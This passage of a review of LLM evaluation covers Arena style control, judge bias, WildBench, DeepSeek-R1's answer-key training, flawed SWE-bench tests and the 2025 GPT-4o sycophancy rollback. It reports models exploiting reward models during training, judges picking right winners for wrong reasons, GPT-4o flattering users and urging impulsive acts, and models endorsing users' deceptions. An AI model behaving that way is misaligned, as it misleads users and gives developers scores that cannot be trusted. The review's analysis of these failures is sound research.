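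Style control lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the features controlled for.

LMSYS points out that these are only correlations. An explanation that works through a problem step by step is both longer and better, and the regression may attribute its win to length rather than content. Formatting can also be part of a good answer. A tenant following instructions for bleeding a radiator, for example, may well need a numbered list. The style-controlled ranking helps show whether a model leads because of its formatting, but it isn't necessarily closer to user intent.

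Style can also hide mistakes, which is a more serious worry. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and LLM judges to rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A higher win rate with such a judge may therefore not mean that a model has improved much in other ways.

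### Preference for one's own answers

A judge might also favour its own answers. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues did not consider this proof of a bias, because they had little data and the judges also favoured some other models.

Dubois and colleagues later had three models judge the same answers, always against GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. But Mistral Large also gave the other three models compared with GPT-4 Turbo higher scores than GPT-4 Turbo did, by 4 to 10 points, against 13 points for itself. It still ranked Claude 3 Opus above itself, and all three judges put the models in the same order.

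On this evidence, self-preference is too small to reverse a large difference in quality, but it could easily change which of two close competitors wins. It has no correction as simple as swapping the order of the answers. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding self-preference to their regression, but they did not test this. Using a judge unrelated to either model avoids the most obvious conflict.

### WildBench: real requests and checklists

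A good judge is of limited use if the requests are unrealistic. One of AlpacaEval's 805 requests is for the capital of Australia, and more than 20 are for recipes. Lin and colleagues took 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. They dropped tasks that three language models had all rated easy, and people removed those that made no sense. The requests average 979 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, largely because real users add conditions and background.

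Each task comes with a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote and people reviewed. In one task, a user wants a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit, with plenty of data, something about young people and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist questions cover whether the essay meets each of these requirements and whether its structure is clear and logical.

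The judge reads the checklist before grading. For single answers, it gives a score from 1 to 10. For comparisons, it compares a model's answer with one from each of three baseline models of different strengths, and rates the model's answer much better (+1), slightly better (+0.5), equal (0), slightly worse (−0.5) or much worse (−1). If the winner is only slightly better and more than 500 characters longer, the result becomes a tie. Leaderboard users who prefer shorter answers can change this margin.

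WildBench's comparison scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the Arena's ratings, though for only six top models. Removing the checklists lowered the correlation of the single-answer scores over all the models only from 0.925 to 0.905, which could be chance with about 14 models. The checklists' main advantage may be that they let a developer see why an answer lost.

Lin and colleagues print six questions for judging the G20 essay. Five repeat conditions from the prompt, and only the one about structure covers something the user left unsaid. WildBench uses real users' requests but cannot collect those users' judgments of which answer was better. Experts wrote the criteria for later benchmarks, which added professional knowledge, but users still did not judge the answers.

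### How reliable judges are in 2026

The judges in these early studies are now obsolete. On *JudgeBench* (2024), which tests LLM judges on difficult pairs of answers, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, little better than chance. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied the prompt and the rating scale.

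On simple ratings, the new judges came close to people on average. They scored how positive or toxic about 500 sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7, and their averages differed from the human averages by only 0.11 points. Errors on individual sentences were larger, at 0.37 points for positivity and usually more than 0.5 for toxicity. For toxicity, the judges' averages were still much closer to the human averages than those of two widely used classifiers, which were off by 0.82 and 1.03 points.

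The judges also had to decide whether answers to very hard exam questions were correct, and they were given the right answer to each question. Their average accuracy was 96.5%. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and settings agreed, which happened for 553 of the 600 questions. The average would have been at least 90% even if every judge had been wrong on the other 47, and a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

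Changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. A scale from −3 to 3 made judges overrate toxicity, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral", while finer scales such as 0 to 100 brought their ratings slightly closer to people's. More detailed prompts improved ratings of toxicity but made almost no difference to ratings of positivity. Having judges reason less before the verdict did not worsen their judgments on the exam questions.

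The choice of judge model mattered most, because judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Some mostly accepted wrong answers, while others mostly rejected right ones. The share of errors that came from accepting wrong answers differed by up to 56 percentage points between judges, and a more detailed prompt lowered it by 29 points. Two laboratories could therefore use equally accurate judges and still reach different conclusions about the same model.

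Repeating a judgement does not reveal this kind of error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 answers three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score every time for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, and Llama's scores were on average 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The people agreed with one another almost perfectly, so noise in their ratings can't explain the gap. These are weak, old judges, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the correlations can't be applied to a frontier model. But any judge can repeat the same mistake, so even a consistent one needs to be compared with people.

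Language models have more trouble as judges when meaning is implied. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, gave five models excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers and asked for one sentence on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the sentences, and trained people rated 60 of them. Claude ranked the models roughly as the people did, but its scores were considerably different in size from theirs. Its faithfulness and correctness ratings for individual excerpts were wrong most often where the speaker's meaning was subtle or not literal.

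This study is small, with only 12 rated sentences per model, and it used an older judge. But its task is unusually close to working out a user's intent. Han and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to screen out weak models, but not to replace human readers. Few researchers check their own judge for such a problem. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a review of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgments.

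## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and the return of the answer key

Language models can judge answers to open requests without a reference, but a model trained heavily on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mathematics and programming are safer to train on, because a program can check whether the result is right. Reasoning models learned largely from such checks, which brought references back as answer keys and unit tests.

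OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which solved 74% of the problems in that year's AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high school students. GPT-4o solved about 10%. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning but did not explain how it computed the rewards. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

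### Training against an answer key

DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and gave it problems with known results. Leaving out some technical safeguards, each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem.
2. A program checks each one. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the key, and for code it runs a set of tests. Say a correct solution gets a reward r of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
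3. Each reward becomes an "advantage", which measures how much better the solution did than the rest of its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
4. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the problem is the sum about the price of books that GPT-4 misjudged in Zheng and colleagues' tests. If 4 of the 16 solutions end in the right answer, $280, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct solution then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73. The same calculation for other groups gives:

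| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on training. If all 16 solutions succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems need to be hard but solvable for the model.

The reference now specifies only the final answer. A model can add up the books in any order, or make a mistake and start again, and still earn full marks if it ends with $280. BLEU would have penalised most of these solutions for differing in wording from a reference solution. But a model also earns full marks when two mistakes happen to cancel out.

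DeepSeek deliberately didn't constrain how the model reached its answers, because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would hold the model back. In 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods. This training included no human examples of reasoning, but the model had already been trained on web pages that contained a good deal of worked reasoning, and some of those pages included answers from OpenAI's models.

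DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they are easier to exploit than an answer key. Its models had exploited such reward models during long training, much as Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers had.

A reliable check also makes extra attempts useful after training. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem it scored 213 points, and with 10,000 it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. A tenant who asked for 10,000 letters to their landlord would have no comparable way to find the best one.

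### Correct answers and preferred answers

OpenAI also compared o1-preview, an early version of o1, with GPT-4o on difficult open-ended prompts. Human trainers saw an unlabeled answer from each model and voted for the better one. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model would not suit every use.

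The prompts were open-ended even in mathematics and coding, so the benefits of reasoning training seem to extend beyond questions with an answer key. But they did not extend to every kind of request. The voters were OpenAI's trainers rather than the people who needed the answers.

DeepSeek's results show the split more clearly, because the company tested its model at each stage of training. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned only from automatic checks. Its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek then built R1 in several more stages. In the table, IFEval is the share of prompts for which the model follows every instruction that a program can check, such as "no commas". AlpacaEval is the length-controlled win rate, and ArenaHard is a score from a language model that judges answers to 500 difficult user requests.

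| Stage | AIME | IFEval | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: automatic checks only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1: imitates a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2: adds training on automatic checks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3: imitates reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1: adds training on checks and preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

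Between DeepSeek's Dev1 and Dev2, training on automatic checks raised the AIME score by 15 points, while AlpacaEval rose by about 6 and ArenaHard fell by about 4. The last stage added a reward model for helpfulness. AIME hardly changed, but AlpacaEval rose by 25 points and ArenaHard by 17. Getting more answers right did little to improve the qualities that judges reward in open requests, so DeepSeek had to train for those separately.

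The size of the last jump is less certain, because R1's training closely resembled the test. DeepSeek built the helpfulness reward by having an earlier model compare pairs of answers, using the prompt format from ArenaHard. It used this reward only in the last 400 steps of the stage, because the model started exploiting it when training ran longer.

To stop its model from mixing languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

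### Does longer reasoning weaken instruction following?

R1-Zero's low IFEval score suggests that a model can get better at solving problems while getting worse at following instructions. Explicit instructions are the easiest part of user intent to observe, so a failure to follow them would be worrying.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a benchmark called MathIF to test this. They took 420 mathematics problems and added one to three instructions to each, such as answering in Chinese or using only lowercase letters. For n instructions, where Iᵢ is 1 if the answer obeys instruction i and 0 if it doesn't, they calculated

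hard accuracy = I₁ · I₂ · … · Iₙ and soft accuracy = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n.

An answer that follows two of three instructions scores 0 on hard accuracy and 0.67 on soft accuracy. The best of 23 reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, averaged 50.7% on hard accuracy and 67.1% on soft.

Models followed instructions less often when their reasoning was longer. This could be because hard problems need more reasoning and leave more room for error. To test this, Fu and colleagues also trained a small model with different limits on the length of its answers. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), its hard accuracy was 19.0% and its average score on mathematics tests was 28.7%. With a limit of 8,000, hard accuracy fell to 14.3% and the mathematics score rose to 39.8%. The drop in hard accuracy is only 20 of the 420 problems, and the results at the limits in between did not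 follow a steady trend.

Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3%, although the share of problems the model solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. This fits Fu and colleagues' explanation that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer.

Rewarding only correct answers can weaken instruction following, but developers can repair the damage by training for both. From DeepSeek's R1-Zero to R1, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 46.6% to 83.3%, while the score on AIME, a math competition, rose slightly. These results count against the claim by some researchers that the trade-off is inherent.

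The size of the effect also varied widely between models. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and 13 had lower IFEval scores when they reasoned before answering. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON (a strict data format), but hurt when models planned the content and then broke a word limit, or added unrequested help, such as an English explanation in an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

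*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) separates these effects by running the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, which rules out differences in training. With reasoning on, IFEval scores fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points in five Qwen3 models. They rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points in three of Tencent's Hunyuan models and stayed level in a fourth. These average changes are small, but in the Qwen3 models between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail.

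Reasoning helped models follow instructions that require a plan for the whole answer, such as a set number of sections, but made them worse at following instructions that depend on exact form, where one stray comma means failure. In the Qwen3 models, scores rose 5.3 points on the first kind and fell 8.5 on the second. Senthil Kumar defined the two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but the same pattern also appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Among answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points, so much of it probably came from longer answers having more chances for a mistake.

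Some models newer than the 2025 Qwen3 models show a similar weakness in a related skill. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests exact operations on characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with reasoning off and 0.819 with it on. Reasoning made almost no difference to the score of Google's Gemma4-31B.

So small and medium-sized open models still had the problem in 2026, but it was more a change in which instructions they failed to follow than a general decline. The largest commercial models may have less trouble, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but one older model is weak evidence.

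### Unit tests that reject correct code

Unit tests are the programming equivalent of an answer key. They partly solve the one-to-many problem, because two programs can share no code and both pass. But whoever writes the tests usually has one particular solution in mind, so the tests may reject other correct programs.

SWE-bench Verified, for two years the standard test of coding agents, shows what can go wrong. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request for an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the old code and must write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes all the hidden tests that accompanied the human programmer's fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts screen 1,699 problems from an earlier one for faults and keeping 500.

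The screening missed a lot. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow. They demanded details of one implementation and rejected other correct ones. In one problem, the human programmer had written a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name. The bug report never mentions the name, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails.
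- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One human fix repaired three bugs at once. The problem describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The narrow tests have the same flaw as the metrics that scored the film-night reply zero. They are harsher than BLEU in one respect, because a single failed test removes all credit, whereas BLEU gives partial credit. The wide tests penalise a programmer for doing exactly what the user requested.

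The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited problems, which makes 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The technology news site The Decoder mistakenly reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The true ceiling could be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the problems o3 usually solved, and the tests for those problems could also reject correct solutions that differ from o3's.

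Some models also had an unfair advantage from exposure to the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not clearly specified in the problem statement, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added it in a later version. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the human fixes or problem texts from memory. Because bad tests lower a model's score and memorised fixes raise it, a gain of a few points could reflect better programming or just more exposure to the answers.

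OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder points out that this may also suit OpenAI, because contamination can make rivals' models look better. However, anyone can inspect the published examples, so the evidence doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

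### BLEU as a reward

References can fail even on code, but an experiment with BLEU suggests they can still be useful for open requests. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and a user's vote. The data contained no references, so they had other language models write some. They then checked how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

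| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 75.6% for the largest reward model, which would bring BLEU even closer.)

This looks very different from the weak correlations in Liu and colleagues' chatbot study, probably mainly because of the references. Here strong models wrote them as answers to the request, while the earlier study used unchecked replies from Twitter and a forum. References from the tiny Qwen model gave weak results, which supports this explanation. Many Arena requests also have some factual content that good answers share. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English, and the better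 answer matched the reference on the figure of 6.1 billion and on the labels for the two languages.

Length explains part of the agreement too, since always choosing the longer answer gets 65.1%. BLEU did worse with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers were 4.5 times as long as those they were compared with.

Chang and colleagues next used BLEU as the reward in the training method that DeepSeek had used for mathematics. They chose 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, on which the untrained model's BLEU score was low. On four benchmarks graded by a language model, training with BLEU raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for training with the smaller reward model and 40.0 for imitating the references directly. Random rewards had almost no effect, so the gain came from BLEU. On Llama-3.1-8B, imitation scored highest, by about a point.

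The human evaluation is weaker evidence. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the two reward-trained models. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second co-author therefore preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of pairs and, depending on the number of ties, may well have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's.

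These results support a return to BLEU only within limits. The method needs an existing good answer to each training request, so it is closer to learning from a better writer than to discovering what users want. The training was also short, and BLEU might fail under heavier optimisation, as ROUGE did for Stiennon and colleagues. BLEU scores matched users' judgments least on mathematics and reasoning tasks, which suit an answer key best but whose correct answers can be written in quite different ways.

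### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers now train judges with answer keys as well. The judge reads two answers, writes out its reasons and picks a winner, and it earns a reward if a human expert picked the same one. But this key is much easier to match by chance than one for a mathematics problem, because a random guess will pick the right winner half the time and will rarely produce a correct figure such as $280.

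Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, therefore tested the reasons. They used a dataset in which human experts had explained their choices, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. A judge then had to list its five most important reasons before giving a verdict, and another model matched them with the experts' points. "Rationale consistency" is the share of the experts' points that the judge found, averaged over all the examples:

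RC = (1/N) · Σ (matched points / expert points).

Each of the judge's reasons can match only one expert point, so a vague reason can't earn credit for several.

In one example, a user asked for adverts for something called "Tips", with the idea of playing a game in advance and a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred the second of two answers, noting that the first left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that the second left out the "in advance" idea. OpenAI's o3 also picked the second answer and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini picked it too but found none of them. Its reasons were the emojis, the clear labels and the answer's own claim that its adverts were under 100 characters, which o3-mini did not check.

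Among the 19 models tested, o3-mini chose the right winner about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second expert would make the same points as the first, and a judge can have a good reason that the first expert didn't mention. Comparing the models is more informative because they were all scored against the same lists.

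Training a Qwen3 judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, so the judge had to do well on both. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37, and accuracy on JudgeBench, the test of difficult pairs, was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone.

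A model that learned from the better judge's verdicts scored 69.1% on creative writing requests, compared with 62.0% for one that learned from the verdict-only judge. Wang and colleagues think this is because such requests often include word limits or required elements, which a judge can miss and still pick the right winner most of the time. They call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually means that a model hides its aims, but their experiments show that judges take shortcuts without showing that they intend to deceive.

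### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI's capabilities in general to keep improving quickly, so the gap could grow even if performance on open-ended tasks improves.

The claim is hard to test because the two kinds of task are usually scored differently. A 15-point gain on AIME can't be compared directly with a 6-point gain in AlpacaEval win rate. RM-Bench, a test for judges that Wang and colleagues also used, at least scores both kinds of task by the same measure, the share of answer pairs in which the judge picks the better answer.

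| Judge | Chat | Mathematics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 67.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5 | 62.6 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 76.7 | 74.3 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on verdicts | 68.7 | 95.9 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 74.9 | 95.5 | 20.6 |

The two older general-purpose models were equally good at judging mathematics and chat. The Qwen3 judges are far better at mathematics and only somewhat better at chat, which supports the idea of a growing gap. However, DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit the pattern, and the Qwen3 judges had special training that the others lacked. The scores measure how well models judge answers rather than how well they write them, but judging matters for writing because developers can hardly train a model towards better answers if their judge can't recognise them.

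DeepSeek's experience points to the same cause. It could train R1-Zero on answer checks for 10,400 steps, but it limited training with the helpfulness reward to 400 steps to keep models from exploiting it. *DeepSeek-R1* says reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

Scores on open-ended tasks have still risen a great deal when developers trained for them, as in the last stage of R1's training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the creative writing score rose from 41.1% to 69.1% after reinforcement learning. Language models graded both, so some of the gain may reflect the judges' preferences more than users'. Published comparisons can also exaggerate the advantage on verifiable tasks. *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, a website that collects comparisons of o1 with earlier models, warns that researchers tend to test the tasks where they expect improvement.

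This evidence clearly shows that developers can check and reward open-ended work less reliably than work with verifiable answers. It is less clear whether the gap in quality between the two is still growing in the best models of late 2026, because measuring it requires reliable judgments of open-ended work, which developers lack.

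## 2025 to 2026: where user approval and user intent part

Developers have no reference answers for open-ended work, but they can use people's reactions. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Arena visitors vote on answers. These ratings record people's impressions when they read an answer, which are usually decent evidence of whether it helped. But a model trained to get favorable ratings can also get them by being agreeable. Researchers call this sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

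Suppose the tenant has drafted a furious letter that threatens to stop paying rent, and asks a model for its opinion. One answer calls the letter powerful. Another warns that a landlord may be able to evict a tenant who withholds rent. A reward model trained to measure quality might give the warning 0.7 and the praise 0.5, while users' thumbs would average 0.6 for the warning and 0.9 for the praise. If the developer gives the thumbs a weight w, the total is

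reward = (1 − w) · quality + w · approval,

which comes to 0.7 − 0.1w for the warning and 0.5 + 0.4w for the praise. Once w passes 0.4, training favours the praise, even though every thumbs-up was sincere and nobody set out to build a flatterer.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

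OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was much more detailed.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the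 flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs reward. The first account describes the clicks as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models, while the second describes them as an additional reward introduced with this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

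OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. The model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which include fixed sets of prompts for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. The users seemed to like the new model.

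The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one partly measured what the update had trained the model to increase. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against evaluating a model with the same people who trained it, and the warning applies equally to evaluating it with the same kind of user feedback.

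Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when the A/B results look good.

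### Llama 4 and the best of 27 variants

Earlier that month, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on Chatbot Arena. According to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, people who tried the model were confused because they did not find it better than lower-ranked models. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released to the public.

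In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to test the public version and tightened their rules.

Testing the released model fixes the mislabelling but does not show whether tuning a model to win votes makes it better. That question came up again within weeks, in a larger dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* covered 2 million Arena battles, with 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

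"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the Arena under false names and could then publish only the best. For January to March 2025, it lists 27 variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that read images. It lists none from academic laboratories.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because each rating contains some luck. If ratings scatter around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation s, the highest of N exceeds the average by roughly

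1.5s for N = 10, 1.9s for N = 20 and 2.0s for N = 27.

The Cohere team submitted two identical copies of a small image-reading model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. If those were the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 10 points, and a company that tested 27 identical copies and kept the highest rating would gain about 20 points from luck.

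Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions. The paper's simulation produced bigger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. By the figures above, s would have to be about 65 points for the first gain and 27 for the second, far more scatter than vote counting produces in the experiment with identical copies. Most of the gain in either case would come from variants that voters really did like more.

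LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* called the simulation's spread arbitrary. It put the gain from luck at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any provider could test variants, that LMArena's policy had been public since March 2024, and that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

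LMArena has the stronger argument about luck, because new votes on a published model remove the effect of luck on its score. But they don't remove the advantage of having chosen, from 27 candidates, the one that Arena visitors like most. LMArena considers this selection a service because a good benchmark should help people find the best model, but it serves users only to the extent that visitors' votes measure what users want.

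### Unequal data

Companies that serve their own models on the Arena also learn what its visitors ask, because they receive every prompt sent to those models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%. The organisers had also quietly stopped showing 205 models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired.

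LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena and accused the paper of leaving out models such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from those with only downloadable weights (29.7%), and together they make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena did not deny showing the leading models more often, but said this gives visitors a better experience.

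To test how much Arena data helps, the Cohere team trained versions of a model on the same amount of text but with different shares of Arena conversations. Increasing the share from none to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that a language model grades ArenaHard, so the experiment did not measure votes, which is a fair objection to any claim about Arena ratings. ArenaHard's ranking of models closely follows the Arena's, but the match could weaken once developers train for the test.

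The uneven gains still suggest that a model can learn to score higher on the Arena without getting much better elsewhere. They don't by themselves show that it learned to flatter, because some of the gain may have come from practice on the kinds of requests that real people send, which is a good way to serve them.

The operators had changed several rules by September 2025. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a model tested before release carries a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes, and LMArena publicly lists every retired model. All providers may test several variants, subject to capacity. LMArena did not adopt the paper's main demands: publishing every private score and capping the number of variants, for example at three at a time. A company can still withdraw a variant that does badly without outsiders knowing.

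### Experiments on flattery

Too many things changed at once in both episodes to tell how much people like sycophantic answers or how those answers affect them. Controlled experiments can separate the effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by comparing advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

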